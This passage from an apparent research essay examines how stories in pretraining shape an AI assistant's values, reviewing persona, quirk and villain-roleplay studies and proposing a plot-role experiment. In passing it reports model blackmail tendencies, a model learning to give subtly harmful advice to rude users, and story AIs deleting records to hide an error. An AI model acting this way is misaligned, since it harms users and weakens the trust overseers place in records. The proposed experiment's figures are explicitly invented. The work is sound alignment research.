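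Researchers also disagree about when a model should see good examples. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last tenth of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that starting late didn't change a model's values. They added short first-person comments to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, judging the preceding text by a written constitution. Models trained on these comments from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Models trained on them only at the end showed neither change, but became harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. The two studies used different materials and tests, which may account for the difference. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to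 think that early text matters. It found internal patterns corresponding to character traits within the first 0.22 percent of one model's pretraining, and these could still be used to steer the model's behavior after post-training.

The commentator is an attractive alternative to a virtuous protagonist. It can condemn Humbert in the middle of *Lolita*, so the model doesn't have to take its values from anyone in the novel. But whatever writes the comments must recognize that Humbert is unreliable, and the assistant must end up resembling the commentator. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when post-training used conversations that didn't match the commentator's voice. Kutasov and colleagues met a similar problem. After training on the constitution, their model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

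It is not even clear that explaining reasons helps. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* reports that training on constitutional material reduced a tendency to blackmail, but that adding deliberation about the material generally made no lasting difference.

### Learning from human characters

*Story Imprinting* reports that, in preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence an assistant significantly more than stories about people did. This gives reason to doubt that a character's influence depends mostly on whether it is an AI. The researchers think the influence of human characters may conflict with Marks and colleagues' account, because a story about two people at an office is no evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

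How closely a character behaved like the assistant mattered more. To trace which characters the assistant imitated, the researchers gave each kind of character a different quirk. When someone said "don't" to them, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10 percent.

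They also compared helpers with people who ask for help, which is the closest anyone has come to testing narrative role. When both were polite, the assistant adopted the helper's quirk about 30 percent of the time and the help-seeker's about 20 percent. The stories hardly have plots, but what plot there is follows the help-seeker's goal. John wants comments on his draft, and Alex is there to give them. So the assistant adopted the supporting character's quirk somewhat more often than that of the character closest to a protagonist, presumably because an assistant's job is more like Alex's.

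Another of the experiments counts against Riedl's hope that the most frequent pattern will prevail. In 5,900 of the 6,000 stories, a helper gives good advice to a polite person. In the other 100, someone insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. A model trained on all of them never gave harmful advice to polite users, but it did so in 16 percent of conversations with rude ones. Although good advice was far more common overall, every insulted helper in the stories gave harmful advice, and the model learned that response to insults.

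A model can learn a character's attitude to a task from narration, even when the character does the task well. In a further set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and never complains, but pauses or stiffens whenever they come up. A model trained on these stories chose spreadsheet work over comforting someone 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories and 66 percent after stories in which the helper's body language suggested pleasure. This supports the idea of narrating an AI's inner life, but a story in which an AI does the right thing resentfully might teach the resentment too.

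### Models that play villains

Language models play virtuous characters more faithfully than villains, whereas a human author can write a convincing murderer without becoming one. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models have the most trouble portraying traits such as deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which conflict with training to be honest and helpful.

*ANIMASK* (2026) measured what the model itself contributes to a role. The researchers stopped 40 books and scripts partway through, had models play the characters from there, and compared each decision with what the same model would do without the role. In about three of four decisions, the model's usual choice was already one the character might make. In the rest, the model tended to hold back out of caution where the character would have gone ahead.

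A model that knows all about Tony Soprano doesn't easily act like him even when asked to, which is reassuring. But this is little evidence about the effect of plot role, because protagonists such as Tony and Walter White are as deceitful and selfish as the people they fight. To learn whether models avoid acting like antagonists or just like immoral characters, researchers would also have to ask them to play honest antagonists such as Javert.

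### Moving the good AI around the plot

None of these experiments changed an AI character's plot role while keeping its conduct the same. Researchers could do this by writing one scene and building three stories around it without changing its wording. In the scene, a hospital pharmacist named Ines asks the AI that keeps the drug records to delete an entry showing that she dispensed the wrong dose. The AI refuses and offers to help her report the mistake. A paragraph of narration explains that it refused because the patient may need treatment and other people have to be able to trust the records.

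| The AI's role | Whose goal organizes the plot? | What the refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | The AI wants to finish an accurate audit before a new system replaces it | Protects the audit |
| Supporting character | A nurse wants to find out why a patient fell ill | Preserves the evidence she needs |
| Antagonist | Ines wants to keep her job | Stands in her way |

All three stories should end the same way, for example with the patient recovering and Ines receiving a warning, because a model might treat a happier ending as a sign of approval. They should also have the same number of words about the AI and reveal the same amount of its thinking. Storytellers usually follow protagonists more closely, so the experiment would otherwise partly measure viewpoint alignment. Separate groups of people could read each version to check that the roles come across as intended, and say whether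 the AI acted rightly and whether the story endorses what it did. If readers of Ines's story approve of the refusal less than the other groups do, the researchers would have to revise that story to separate the effect of role from the effect of approval.

The researchers would need thousands of such sets with different people, places and temptations. They would train copies of one base model on each version, plus a copy on no stories and another on the scenes without any plot, and give all of them the same post-training. The tests should be unlike the stories. Suppose that the copy without stories misbehaves in 40 percent of them. Different explanations would then predict different results, roughly like these invented ones:

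| What the model learns from | AI as protagonist | AI as supporting character | AI as antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, whatever its role | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mainly the protagonist | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Anyone but the antagonist | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The figure is 45 percent because Ines is the protagonist of the third story, and a model that learned from her would learn to cover up mistakes. With 1,000 tests per copy, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two rates of about 20 percent by 1.8 points, so a gap of 15 points would be easy to detect. Training runs also differ by chance, so the researchers would need to train several copies of each version. They should repeat the tests after further reinforcement learning, because such effects have often faded.

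An easier first step would be to borrow the quirks from *Story Imprinting*. Each story would have two equally well-behaved AIs, one the protagonist and the other a supporting character. In half the stories, the protagonist would compare things to otters and the supporting character would compare them to octopuses. The other half would swap the animals, and a separate copy of the model would be trained on each half. The animal each copy mentioned more often in its conversations as an assistant would show which AI it had taken after.

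The full experiment should also include stories in which the AI agrees to delete the entry. Wicked computers in stories have usually been antagonists, and Riedl treats antagonists as examples of what to avoid. But if a model learns from AI characters whatever their role, it could learn to delete the entry as readily from an antagonist as from a hero.
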